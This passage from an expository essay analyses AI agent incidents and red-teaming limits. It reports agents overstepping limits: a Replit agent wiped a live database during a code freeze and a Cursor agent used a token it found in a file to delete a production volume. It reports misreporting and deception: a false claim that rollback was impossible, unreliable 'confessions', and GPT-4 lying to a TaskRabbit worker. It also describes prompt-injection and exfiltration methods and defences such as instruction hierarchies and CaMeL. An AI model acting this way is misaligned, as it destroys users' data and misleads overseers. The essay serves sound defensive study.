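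Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change a live system. During the freeze, the agent's database queries came back empty, and it then ran commands that wiped the live data. SaaStr calls the commands destructive but does not name them.

Lemkin said he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr links the warnings to the freeze, while The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) takes the figure from a video in which he also complained about invented records. The freeze existed only as text in the model's input, because Replit had no setting that locked the app or its database. On 20 July, Lemkin wrote that nobody could enforce a freeze in such a product, and the agent broke his freeze again seconds later.

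Replit gave each app a single database for both development and live use. Lemkin had assumed that development and live data were separate. The agent didn't have to find a password to reach the live records, so any mistake it made while building the app could affect them.

When Lemkin asked about recovering the data, the agent told him that a rollback (returning the database to an earlier state) was impossible and that it had destroyed every version. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Lemkin called the agent's answer a lie, but SaaStr also mentions that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. A model without that information can give a confident wrong answer with no intent to deceive.

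The invented data may have had little to do with the deletion. The Register reports that Lemkin first complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and only afterwards that it had deleted the database. He later described 4,000 records of fictional people. SaaStr says the agent tried to conceal the deletion, but The Register's account does not show that it invented these people to do so.

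Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Fortune reported that he announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss an app without changing it. Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. Lemkin told Fortune that next time he would challenge an agent that said it had deleted his database.

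### PocketOS, Cursor and Railway

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model.

The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

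1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a login did not work.
2. Without being asked, it set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk on which Railway stores a customer's data.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It used the token to send a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. The request contained the operation, volumeDelete, and the volume's ID.
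5. Railway deleted the volume, which held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds.

The agent had written rules never to guess and never to run destructive git commands unless the user asked. Crane says these match Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules. The agent sent a request to a cloud provider, which is not a git command, so the second rule did not literally cover it, though the rule's purpose was clear enough.

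On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

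### Where the accounts of PocketOS conflict

Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees with Crane that nobody told the agent to delete anything and that it treated deletion as a step towards fixing something else. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task, but neither company describes it that way.

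The same entry calls the agent autonomous, but Crane wrote in a later post, quoted on Hacker News, that it "wasn't autonomous" and that Cursor was in plan mode, which Cursor advertises as read-only until the user approves a plan. If Crane is right, a safeguard in Cursor failed as well. In his original post, he complained about an earlier bug in plan mode, which a member of Cursor's team had acknowledged in December 2025, but he did not say that the mode was on during the deletion. Some commenters did not believe him. Others said they had seen coding agents edit files in plan mode, and suspected that the mode was little more than another instruction to the model. A log from Cursor could show whether the mode was on, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

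Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane created it to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know it could delete volumes. He claims that Railway's tokens cannot be limited at all. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that this one had the widest access available. Narrower tokens did exist, but Abdelwahab's list does not include an ordinary token limited to one kind of operation, such as changing domains, which is what Crane thought he had. Abdelwahab also concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice of access obvious.

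Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had received a token with full permissions (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Crane and Abdelwahab both say that the agent found the token in a file on the machine, where nothing kept it from reading the file, though Cooper's wording could suggest that Crane handed the token over.

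The accounts differ most about how much data was lost. Crane believed the recent backups were gone, because Railway stored them in the volume and its documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes them. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data. But Abdelwahab says the backups only looked unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site. Railway could not tell Crane for more than 30 hours whether it could recover anything. Cooper's team then restored the data within 30 minutes of Cooper and Crane making contact, and both companies confirmed the recovery. The harm was therefore a weekend of disruption for PocketOS and its customers.

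Railway had a safeguard against this kind of mistake in its dashboard, where it waited 48 hours after a person deleted a volume before destroying the data, but the agent used the API, which deleted the volume at once. A customer, sungkhum, asked about this in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* and learned that the dashboard had had the delay for some time. Railway has since added the delay to the API and to the backups, and says it will make clearer what access each token gives.

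Cooper first told Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that Railway had evals, or tests of AI behaviour, for it. Railway does run such tests on the assistant in its own dashboard, but the agent that deleted the volume came from another company and called the API directly.

### Five causes, and the change that would have stopped each loss

Five separate weaknesses contributed to the two losses or could have.

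| Cause | SaaStr | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgement by the model | It ran destructive commands after empty query results | It deleted a volume to clear a login error |
| Excessive permissions | An agent doing development work could change live data | The token covered the whole Railway account |
| No confirmation step | The agent had orders to get approval, but nothing enforced them | The API deleted the volume at once |
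| Shared test and live environments | One database served both | Commenters suspect a shared volume; Railway has not confirmed it |
| Backups stored with the data | Not a factor, since the rollback worked | The volume's own backups became unavailable; off-site copies survived |

Separate test and live databases would have been enough to protect SaaStr's live data, because the same mistake by the agent would have emptied only a test copy. SaaStr reached this conclusion too, and Replit made the change. A confirmation box would have been less reliable because, as Willison predicted, users may click through it.

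The 48-hour delay would have prevented PocketOS's data loss. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so he would have had almost two days left to undo it. The delay would have worked regardless of what the model did or which token Crane had stored.

A token that could not delete volumes would also have saved PocketOS's data. Railway's narrower tokens might not have, because if staging and production shared a volume, even a token limited to staging might have let the agent delete it. Commenters on Hacker News think they did share one, mainly because the agent later wrote that it had not checked whether they did.

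Crane also wanted Railway to require confirmation before deleting anything. Commenters replied that an API has no one to type "DELETE", and that an agent would supply whatever the API required. One commenter had built APIs that first return a list of what a command would destroy and a code needed to proceed, but an agent could send back that code too. The confirmation would have to reach a person through a channel the agent cannot use, which is why Crane's proposal includes text messages and email.

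With a recent backup at a different provider, PocketOS could have reopened with a few hours of missing bookings instead of three months, though the deletion would still have happened. Many commenters blamed Crane for having no such backup and for leaving a powerful token where an agent could read it. In his post, Crane accepts almost none of this blame. But he had relied on Cursor's advertised protection against destructive commands and on a feature that Railway called backups.

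Better judgement by the model would have prevented both deletions, and both customers had written instructions to try to get it. Crane concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". To defend against prompt injection, David C recommends restricting a model to the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is reading. That would not have prevented the deletions either, because the customers had the right to delete their own data.

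### What an agent's "confession" is worth

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent quoted the rules it had been given and listed how it had broken them. It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not read Railway's documentation. Crane published the reply as a written confession and called it "the agent on the record".

The model generated the confession like any other reply, from a conversation that included the rules and the earlier tool calls. It could also draw on any reasoning it wrote before the deletion, if the harness had kept it. It had no other record of what led to the request. The statement about guessing might be correct, or it might be a plausible explanation that fits the log.

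An agent's account of its own actions can be far from the truth. Replit's agent said it had destroyed every version of the database, but the rollback worked. It also said it had "panicked", a word that SaaStr and Fortune both repeated, although nobody can check it. Agents usually explain themselves in whatever form the user requests. When Lemkin asked this one to rate the severity of its actions out of 100, it gave a rating.

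Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* argues that a chatbot cannot confess and that nobody should expect it to divide the blame accurately. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* also advises caution because some of the details come from the chatbot itself. On Hacker News, a few commenters defended asking models to explain their mistakes. One cited experiments in which patients with surgically separated brain hemispheres sincerely gave false reasons for their own actions, but argued that a model's explanation can still help identify what in its input triggered a mistake. Another said, without giving data, that models' explanations match independent analysis more often than chance.

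An agent's confession may be useful as a list of things to check. Crane could compare the quoted rules with his project's files, and Railway could look up whether the two environments shared a volume. But a confession is weak evidence of cause, and this one was also one-sided because it covered only the agent's conduct and left out the token's wide access and the missing delay. Someone who relied on it would have written the model a stricter rule and left the API as it was. Railway's explanation of its own API is better evidence about the token and the delay, although Railway has a reputation to protect.

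### Reports from July to October 2026

More reports followed, with less evidence. In July, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the live database of a personal web project. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) retells the post without a second source, so the case is unconfirmed. The developer, who was reworking pages that compared software tools, had connected the agent directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure on its own.

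The command in this case does not sound dangerous. The agent used Prisma, a toolkit for managing databases, to compare two versions of the database's structure. Prisma needs a "shadow" database for this, a disposable database that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead. Prisma emptied all 22 tables, including the site's users and reviews and almost 130 entries about tools, then began to rebuild the structure from outdated files. Two tables disappeared completely because those files did not include them. The developer recovered much of the data from backups and other sources but had to rebuild and refill parts of the site.

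A filter that looked for words such as "delete" would have missed this command. As at SaaStr, a separate test database would have prevented the loss. A read-only account for the live data would have prevented it too. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) calls such disasters failures of tools, not of agents. Madden wrote the post for the company that makes Prisma, in a series about its product Prisma Next, so the company has an interest in selling better tools as the answer. The post also mentions an agent that dropped 87 tables after a warning about a database's structure, and another that deleted a cloud database and its snapshots.

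In September, TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported a developer's claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The claim is unconfirmed and came from a Reddit post that its author has since deleted.

The October report concerns the Swedish edition of the television competition *The Challenge*. The finished edit of the season was deleted weeks before broadcast, and the backup system failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors have to cut the whole season again. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* cites unnamed sources quoted in the newspaper Aftonbladet, who say that an AI agent with access to the production server deleted the edit. TV4, the broadcaster that commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. The loss seems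 well established, but the agent's role in it is uncertain. Both explanations could be true if a person gave an agent access it should not have had.

### Why these reports give no failure rate

None of these reports includes the number of sessions in which an agent could have deleted live data but did not. Ten deletions in a year would be a rate of one in 100,000 if agents could have deleted live data in a million sessions, or one in 100 million if they could have done so in a billion. At either rate, a few hundred test runs would probably miss the failure.

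The number of deletions is just as uncertain. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, and Lemkin was already posting about Replit when the agent deleted his data. A developer who restores a backup in ten minutes has little reason to tell anyone, and a large company may have good reason to keep a deletion private. Some reported cases may be exaggerated or, like the television edit, may have another cause.

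Incident registers do not solve this, because they start from published reports. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* lists the PocketOS deletion as one incident with three reports, so a count of reports would include it three times. According to the OECD entry, the agent deleted all of PocketOS's backups, but Railway's account contradicts this.

Human engineers also delete live databases by mistake, and one Hacker News commenter thought a person could easily have deleted the same Railway volume. Finding out whether agents do it more often would require counting deletions by people and by agents, and how often each works with access that lets them delete live data.

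## Why could red teams with a chat endpoint not find these failures?

A few hundred test runs would probably miss a failure as rare as the deletion of a live database, and a red team with only a chat endpoint would miss it no matter how many runs it did. Cursor's agent deleted PocketOS's data by sending a request to Railway, and a chat endpoint isn't connected to Railway or any other system. A tester might get the model to write out the same deletion request word for word, but the request would never be sent.

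If each test independently has a probability p of producing a failure that the tester notices, the chance of finding the failure at least once in n tests is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When the failure needs a component that the tested system lacks, p is zero, and neither more tests nor cleverer prompts will find it. In the finished product, which has the component, the same failure may have a p well above zero.

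### When the component is there but the failure is rare

If a product fails once in every 1,000 uses, a red team that runs 500 tests has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.999^500) of seeing the failure. It will more likely see nothing and record a pass. If customers then use the product a million times, about 1,000 of those uses will fail.

The team would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Its 500 clean results only loosely limit the failure rate. A product that failed in 0.6% of uses would still pass all 500 tests about 5% of the time, and it would fail about 6,000 times in a million uses.

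These figures hold only if the tester recognises every failure. If she recognises half of them, the 39% falls to 22%. Some of the memory attacks would be easy to overlook because the agent finished the user's task and got only one name wrong.

Assuming that the tests are independent is also generous, because 500 rewordings of one request may exercise the same small part of a product and so count for far fewer than 500 tests. But a good tester creates rare conditions deliberately. Suppose an agent deletes live data only when a login fails (one task in 100), a powerful token is within reach (one in 20) and the model chooses deletion as the remedy (one in 50). If these conditions are independent, all three occur together in one task in 100,000, and 500 ordinary tasks would give the tester a 0.5% chance of seeing the deletion. If she breaks the login and puts the token within reach herself, only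 the model's choice is left to chance, and 150 tests raise her odds of seeing it to 95%.

To find these failures, a red teamer needs a system with logins and tokens, and she also has to think of the conditions that cause them. Those conditions became easy to name only after the PocketOS incident. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a Carnegie Mellon University paper, acknowledges that it is often unclear how to look for failures that emerge only in rare situations. It recommends randomised tests and varied conditions, which raise the odds of finding such failures by chance.

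### What five of the failures needed

The table below lists five earlier cases and the conditions each required. The first three were researchers' demonstrations, and the last two were accidents with real losses. "Outsider's text" is text that reaches the model but was not supplied by the user. "Stored state" is anything kept from earlier use that the failure depended on, and "destructive authority" is the power to delete or overwrite live data.

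| Case | Outsider's text | Private data | Way out | Stored state | Destructive authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Open web page | Name the user typed | Link the user clicks | Not needed | Not needed |
| SpAIware, 2024 | Web page or document | User's messages | Image address | Memory entry | Not needed |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Email | Mail and files | Image address, fetched through Teams | Email in the mailbox | Not needed |
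| Replit, 2025 | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Live records | Yes |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Token in a file, live volume | Yes |
| **Chat endpoint** | Only if the tester pastes it | Only what the tester types | No | No | No |

Of the five failures, a red team with a chat endpoint could have come closest to finding Bing Chat's. A tester could have pasted in the page, typed a name and seen a link containing that name in the reply. She would not have learned that Bing Chat blocked a jailbreak typed by the user but obeyed the same words on a web page. Each of the other four failures needed at least two things that a chat endpoint lacks.

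Adding one component to the endpoint would not have exposed all of these failures. With a browser attached, testers could have reproduced the full Bing Chat attack, but the browser would not have helped them find the two deletions, which involved no outsider and no leak.

The routes in the "way out" column depend on the app that displays the reply. An image leaks data only when software loads it, and a tester who calls the model directly sees only a line of code containing a web address. As Willison noted, OpenAI fixed ChatGPT's image leak in the app, so tests of the model alone would have given the same results before and after the fix.

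### What the GPT-4 red team tested

GPT-4 is a useful check on this argument because OpenAI described its red teaming in some detail and soon afterwards connected ChatGPT to outside services. The *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, reports that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and that more than 50 took part. Most came from fairness, alignment research, trust and safety, disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education or healthcare. They tested early versions of the model, including one with minimal safety measures, and later versions with safeguards still in development. OpenAI's own staff tested the launch version on 10 March 2023.

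The card lists 12 areas of risk:

- hallucinations
- harmful content
- harms of representation, allocation and quality of service
- disinformation and influence operations
- conventional and unconventional weapons
- privacy
- cybersecurity
- risky emergent behaviour
- interactions with other systems
- economic impacts
- acceleration of AI development
- overreliance

In most of these areas, the danger lies in the text of a reply or in what a person does with it. In cybersecurity, for instance, the question was whether GPT-4 could help an attacker. The experts found that it could explain flaws in short pieces of code and draft realistic phishing messages, but was poor at building working exploits. In privacy, the question was whether someone could use GPT-4 to identify private individuals. OpenAI does not mention prompt injection in the body of the card.

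The headline measurements also concerned replies. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did. That spring, Greshake's team had GPT-4 forward a party invitation to everyone in an address book. Nothing in the email or the model's output would have counted as disallowed content, so a model with a perfect score on this measure could still have forwarded the email.

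Some of GPT-4's testing did go beyond a chat endpoint. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) put GPT-4 in a loop in which it could run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. ARC tested whether this agent could make money, copy itself to new servers and make itself harder to shut down, and found it ineffective at these tasks. In one test, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, and the model claimed to have a vision impairment. This exchange did put a stranger's words into the model's input, but ARC was studying what the model might do to the worker, who was not trying to take control of the model.

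In another test, a red teamer gave GPT-4 tools for searching scientific papers and the web, looking up molecules, proposing variations on them and checking whether suppliers sold those variations. Starting from a leukaemia drug, GPT-4 found similar compounds that were on sale. OpenAI warned that someone could use the same method to find substitutes for a dangerous compound. The red teamer also tried to order one of the chemicals. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the red teamer's home.

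This tested a model inside a working system, where its actions had real consequences, but the potential wrongdoer was the user. The setup already contained much of what an indirect injection needs. Strangers write the papers and web pages that the model read, and the prompt that OpenAI published also offered it tools for placing orders and sending email. Hidden instructions in one of those pages might have made GPT-4 order something the user did not want. OpenAI reports no test of that kind, and a missing component can't explain the gap. Testers can't see a page take control of the model unless the test includes a hostile page, whichever tools the model has.

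OpenAI also wrote that powerful AI systems "should be evaluated and adversarially tested in context". Its stated reason was concern about harmful feedback loops among AI systems or between systems and people, and about correlated decisions, as when several banks take economic advice from GPT-4 and unintentionally make the same bets, though the phrase alone sounds like a call to test finished products. Elsewhere in the card, it asked developers to plan for real-world vulnerabilities and adversarial attempts. That request is broad enough to include a malicious web page, but OpenAI did not single that out.

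OpenAI's card showed that a hostile system message was among the most effective ways to break GPT-4's safeguards, a finding that looks more important in hindsight. In the card's example, the person misusing the model writes the system message. Greshake's mock mail app was carelessly built to put incoming emails into system messages, so any stranger with the user's address could have used the weakness that a model-level red team had found.

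The experts were only partly to blame, because Greshake's team named indirect prompt injection only in February 2023, about six months after OpenAI began recruiting. But the idea was public by the time OpenAI ran its final internal tests. On 1 March, Willison had already written that letting chatbots read arbitrary text from untrusted sources was "a huge recipe for trouble". OpenAI acknowledged that its way of finding experts probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. Its system card, reprinted in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), also described the exercise as "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks".

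### Plugin flaws that OpenAI found before release

OpenAI announced ChatGPT's plugins on 23 March 2023. Willison wrote that day that they made ChatGPT, previously only an interface to a language model, much more interesting as a general-purpose tool. This time OpenAI's red teamers, both staff and outside partners, had tested the plugins. The launch post, *ChatGPT Plugins*, listed their findings: without safeguards, plugins could carry out "sophisticated prompt injection", send fraudulent and spam emails, get around safety restrictions and misuse the information that ChatGPT sent them.

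So a failure to detect the problem does not explain the plugin attacks. The testers had the components and found the problem, and OpenAI released the plugins with safeguards, at first to a small group of users. Eight weeks later, Rehberger's web page made ChatGPT fetch a user's email through Zapier, one of the first 12 outside plugins.

It is not entirely clear what went wrong, because OpenAI does not say whether the red team repeated its attacks with the safeguards on, or whether anyone tried two plugins together. The company may have believed that its safeguards dealt with the findings. WebPilot, the page reader in Rehberger's demonstration, was not among the first 12 plugins, so the testers may never have had both plugins from the demonstration.

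In the launch post, OpenAI discussed the risks of its own plugins one at a time, which shows how an attack across two plugins could be missed. The browser could fetch pages but not submit forms. The code interpreter ran in a sealed environment without internet access. The retrieval plugin, which searched a user's files, notes and emails, only added text to the conversation, and OpenAI concluded that it "doesn't have any external effects" and that the main risk was data authorisation and privacy. That is reasonable for a retrieval plugin on its own, but emails contain text written by strangers, and another plugin in the same conversation could have external effects. EchoLeak later combined text from a stranger with an external effect in Microsoft's Copilot, where a retrieved email led to an outgoing image request.

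Testing combinations of plugins is much more work than testing each one alone. Rehberger later counted 445 plugins in the store, which make 98,790 possible pairs, not counting larger combinations. No red team would try them all by hand, but it could test a general rule, such as Rehberger's proposal that one plugin's output should not be able to trigger another, by looking for ways to break it.

OpenAI also knew about ChatGPT's image leak for eight months before the first repair, while the product was on sale. Google released Antigravity with flaws that Rehberger had already reported in Windsurf. In both cases the flaws had already been found, but someone still had to decide whether to delay the product, change it or accept the risk.

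The public accounts of EchoLeak and the Replit deletion don't describe what the companies tested before release. Microsoft's red team does test whole products, so it may have tried injections against Copilot and missed the route through Teams, or it may never have tried that kind of attack. The table shows that reproducing these failures required more than a chat endpoint, but it doesn't show whether the companies used only a chat endpoint in their testing.

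### Products built after the model was tested

A model's developer can test only the products that exist at the time, or mock versions of products it expects. When OpenAI's experts started testing GPT-4 in August 2022, the company had not yet released ChatGPT or connected it to users' mailboxes. OpenAI has also changed ChatGPT's memory feature several times since adding it, so thorough testing of the original version would have revealed little about the later ones.

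IEEE Spectrum quotes Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teaming, as saying that if the system under test keeps changing, "we're just chasing the past". That seems too pessimistic for changes to a harness, because a company can rerun its tests whenever it adds a component, as software companies routinely do. The problem is more serious when different companies make the components.

PocketOS is the clearest example. Anthropic trained the model, Claude Opus 4.6, Cursor wrote the harness, Railway built the API and Crane created the token. Railway's own behavioural tests covered a different agent. Anthropic could have tested the model with an invented cloud provider and token, which might have revealed a tendency to delete things to clear an error, but could not have revealed that Railway's API skipped the 48-hour delay. The combination of model, harness, API and token may have existed only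 at PocketOS, where nobody was running a red team.

Researchers can build some missing components themselves. Greshake's team did so in early 2023 with simulated search and mail tools, using models that OpenAI sold to developers. Anyone with similar access to GPT-4 before its release could have built such a harness and tested more than a chat endpoint. This weakens any claim that the general problem could not have been found. But a mock harness can't reveal mistakes in another developer's real one, such as a link filter that misses one form of Markdown.

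### AI red teams and cybersecurity red teams

Red teaming in cybersecurity, the older tradition, starts from the whole system. A team first agrees with the system's owner on the aims and limits of the exercise, then scans for ways in, analyses the weaknesses it finds and exploits them. To compare the two traditions, Sinha and colleagues reviewed 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming, and recorded which stages of such an exercise the papers covered.

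Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, but none reported agreeing on aims and limits, scanning, analyzing vulnerabilities, or exploiting ordinary software. The cyber papers covered more stages but described no attacks on AI components.

EchoLeak required skill in both attacking language models and web security. Aim Labs had to word an email so that a language model would obey it, as in the attacks in the AI papers. It also had to get an image past the browser's list of approved domains, or the browser would have refused to load it. A team that knew only web security would have had no reason to send the email.

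The comparison is limited as evidence because it counts only what researchers published, and companies may test in ways they never write up. A cyber paper about an office network with no AI in it could not have reported an attack on an AI component, so the zero may partly reflect the choice of systems. Several of the same researchers also wrote the underlying review, and they use it to argue that the two traditions should merge, with AI red teaming becoming a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. CISA's *AI Red Teaming* similarly treats AI red teaming as one part of the testing and evaluation that engineers have applied to software for more than four decades, and advises AI evaluators to build on that work rather than start over.

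Sinha and colleagues also describe the opposing view. Its supporters think that AI systems and conventional software are different in kind, and that each needs red teams that concentrate on its own core problems. They favour separate centres for reporting AI flaws and reward schemes with their own rules. They also worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast.

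*Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that prompt-based testing and traditional cyber red teaming need different expertise and test environments because they aim to assess different things, so neither can replace the other. The specialists in nuclear risk and healthcare who tested GPT-4, for example, could judge answers that a network security tester could not. But the same reasoning counts against relying on prompts alone. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* objects to definitions of red teaming that focus on prompts, because they drop part of the term's original meaning, and it cites some experts who consider prompt hacking closer to stress testing. OpenAI had a similar worry in 2023, when it said in a footnote to the GPT-4 card that it was working towards clearer terms than "red team", partly to avoid "false assurances".

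Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route, whether it runs through a model or through ordinary software. They add that components that are each safe alone can be unsafe together, as the retrieval plugin and a plugin with outside effects would be. Engineers can also build a secure system from insecure components if they add the right controls, such as Railway's 48-hour delay. That delay would have protected PocketOS's data from the same mistake by the same model, but a red team that tested only the model would have recorded the same result with or without it.

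## Are these failures of the model or of the product?

One objection to blaming the integrations is that the model was already defective, and the integrations only made the defect more harmful. Bing Chat, ChatGPT and Copilot all followed instructions in text that they should have treated as data. A tester can check for this without connecting the model to a mailbox, by pasting a document with planted instructions into a chat and asking for a summary. If the model follows the instructions, she has found the weakness behind most of the attacks described so far.

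David C's explanation is that models do not separate instructions from data. Many researchers would accept this, and *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls it the common diagnosis. If it is right, every product that reads strangers' text inherits the flaw from its model, and companies that repair one product at a time do not fix the cause.

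### What a pasted document can reveal

The pasted-document test measures susceptibility, meaning how readily a model obeys instructions in material it was only supposed to process. OpenAI's experts could have run this test on GPT-4 in 2022, and a bad result would have been a good reason not to connect the model to anyone's email.

But the result would not have shown how much harm a model could do by obeying planted instructions, because that depends on the data and actions a product gives the model and on the ways data can leave the product. A model that obeys one planted instruction in ten might spoil some summaries in a news reader, but in Copilot it could leak a merger contract.

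Pasting a document also labels its text as part of the user's message, whereas a web page or email would normally be labeled as a tool result. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), developers train models to trust instructions from the user more than those in tool output, so a model might obey a pasted instruction that it would ignore in a search result. However, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found low failure rates for attacks made directly through chat and higher rates for attacks through tools and outside content.

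### Training a model to rank its instructions

If susceptibility is the root of the problem, the obvious remedy is to train it away. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI made the first well-known attempt in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They argued that models gave a developer's instructions and a stranger's text the same priority. They wanted models to prioritize the developer's system message, then the user's message, then anything from tools.

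Users' requests are also lower-priority instructions, so the model could not ignore all such instructions. Wallace and colleagues therefore divided them into aligned instructions, which fit the developer's purpose, and misaligned ones, which oppose it or are unrelated to it. If a developer sets up a car sales bot, a request to speak Spanish is aligned, while an order to sell a car for a dollar is misaligned. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if it had never seen the misaligned instructions. To produce training examples for browsing, they trained a second model to plant instructions in search results and rewarded it for confusing the first.

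Robustness improved by up to 63% on attacks like those in the training data, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack the researchers had deliberately left out, including injections through tools other than the browser. The model also ignored or refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected that powerful attacks would still work. Willison reports in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* that Rehberger soon tested GPT-4o mini, a later OpenAI model with this protection, and concluded that system instructions were "still not a security boundary".

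OpenAI's later work made the ranking more precise. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use the order system, developer, user, tool. They start with the set of all possible replies, B₀, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of the i-th source. Going down the ranking, the rule is:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one reply satisfies both
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

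Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for a reply in Spanish. The model can follow both instructions, so it should answer in Spanish without revealing the PIN. If a web page then contains an instruction to reveal the PIN, no permitted reply can follow it, so the model should ignore that instruction.

The rule is less clear when the user has asked for a summary and an email asks the assistant to forward it to everyone in the address book. The assistant could do both, so unless the request for a summary implicitly rules out everything else, the instructions do not conflict and, under the rule, the model should follow both.

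Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on simple tasks like the PIN task. An attacking model wrote a message that conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, tried it on the current version of GPT-5 Mini and revised it. A short program checked whether GPT-5 Mini had followed the higher-ranked instruction. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's internal test of prompt injections against agents, which includes attempts to make them send malicious emails, the score rose from 44% to 100%, so the training carried over to cases well outside the PIN tasks.

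The 100% came from a fixed set of attacks. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models and improve their attempts as they went. These attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one. About 0.4% of individual attempts on the retrained model worked, but the attackers made 52 attempts per task on average. Adding a second model to check the replies cut their success to 7.1% of tasks. The retrained model lost a little quality in ordinary conversation.

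This is a large improvement, and every product built on the model would get it at once. But a ranking by source works only if the harness labels the sources correctly, which *When Context Gets Root* calls a security requirement. Greshake's mock mail app put strangers' emails in system messages, ChatGPT added saved memories to the system instructions, and Claude's Chrome extension treated an attacker's prompt as the user's. In all three products, even a model that ranked its sources perfectly would have given the attacker's words too much authority.

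Some requests also require the model to take instructions from a third party. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts users' tasks by how much they leave open. A user may state the action and all its details, state the action but leave the details to a document ("pay this bill"), or ask the agent to do whatever the document says. Attacks succeeded much more often on tasks of the third kind. The developer who asked Antigravity to follow an online guide had set it a task of this kind, and a model trained to ignore all instructions on web pages could not have done what he asked.

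### Planning before reading

The alternative is to assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and to build the product so that the attacker can then do little harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes six ways to keep untrusted data from influencing which actions an agent takes. The best-known system of this type is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind and others introduced in 2025.

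CaMeL builds on a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. The privileged model can use tools and is never given untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's results in named slots, and the privileged model can have the software display a slot's contents without receiving them itself.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains what CaMeL adds, using a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

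1. The privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
2. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, which must return an email address and nothing else.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. These tags are the "capabilities" in the name. The address came from an email, so its tag marks it as untrusted.
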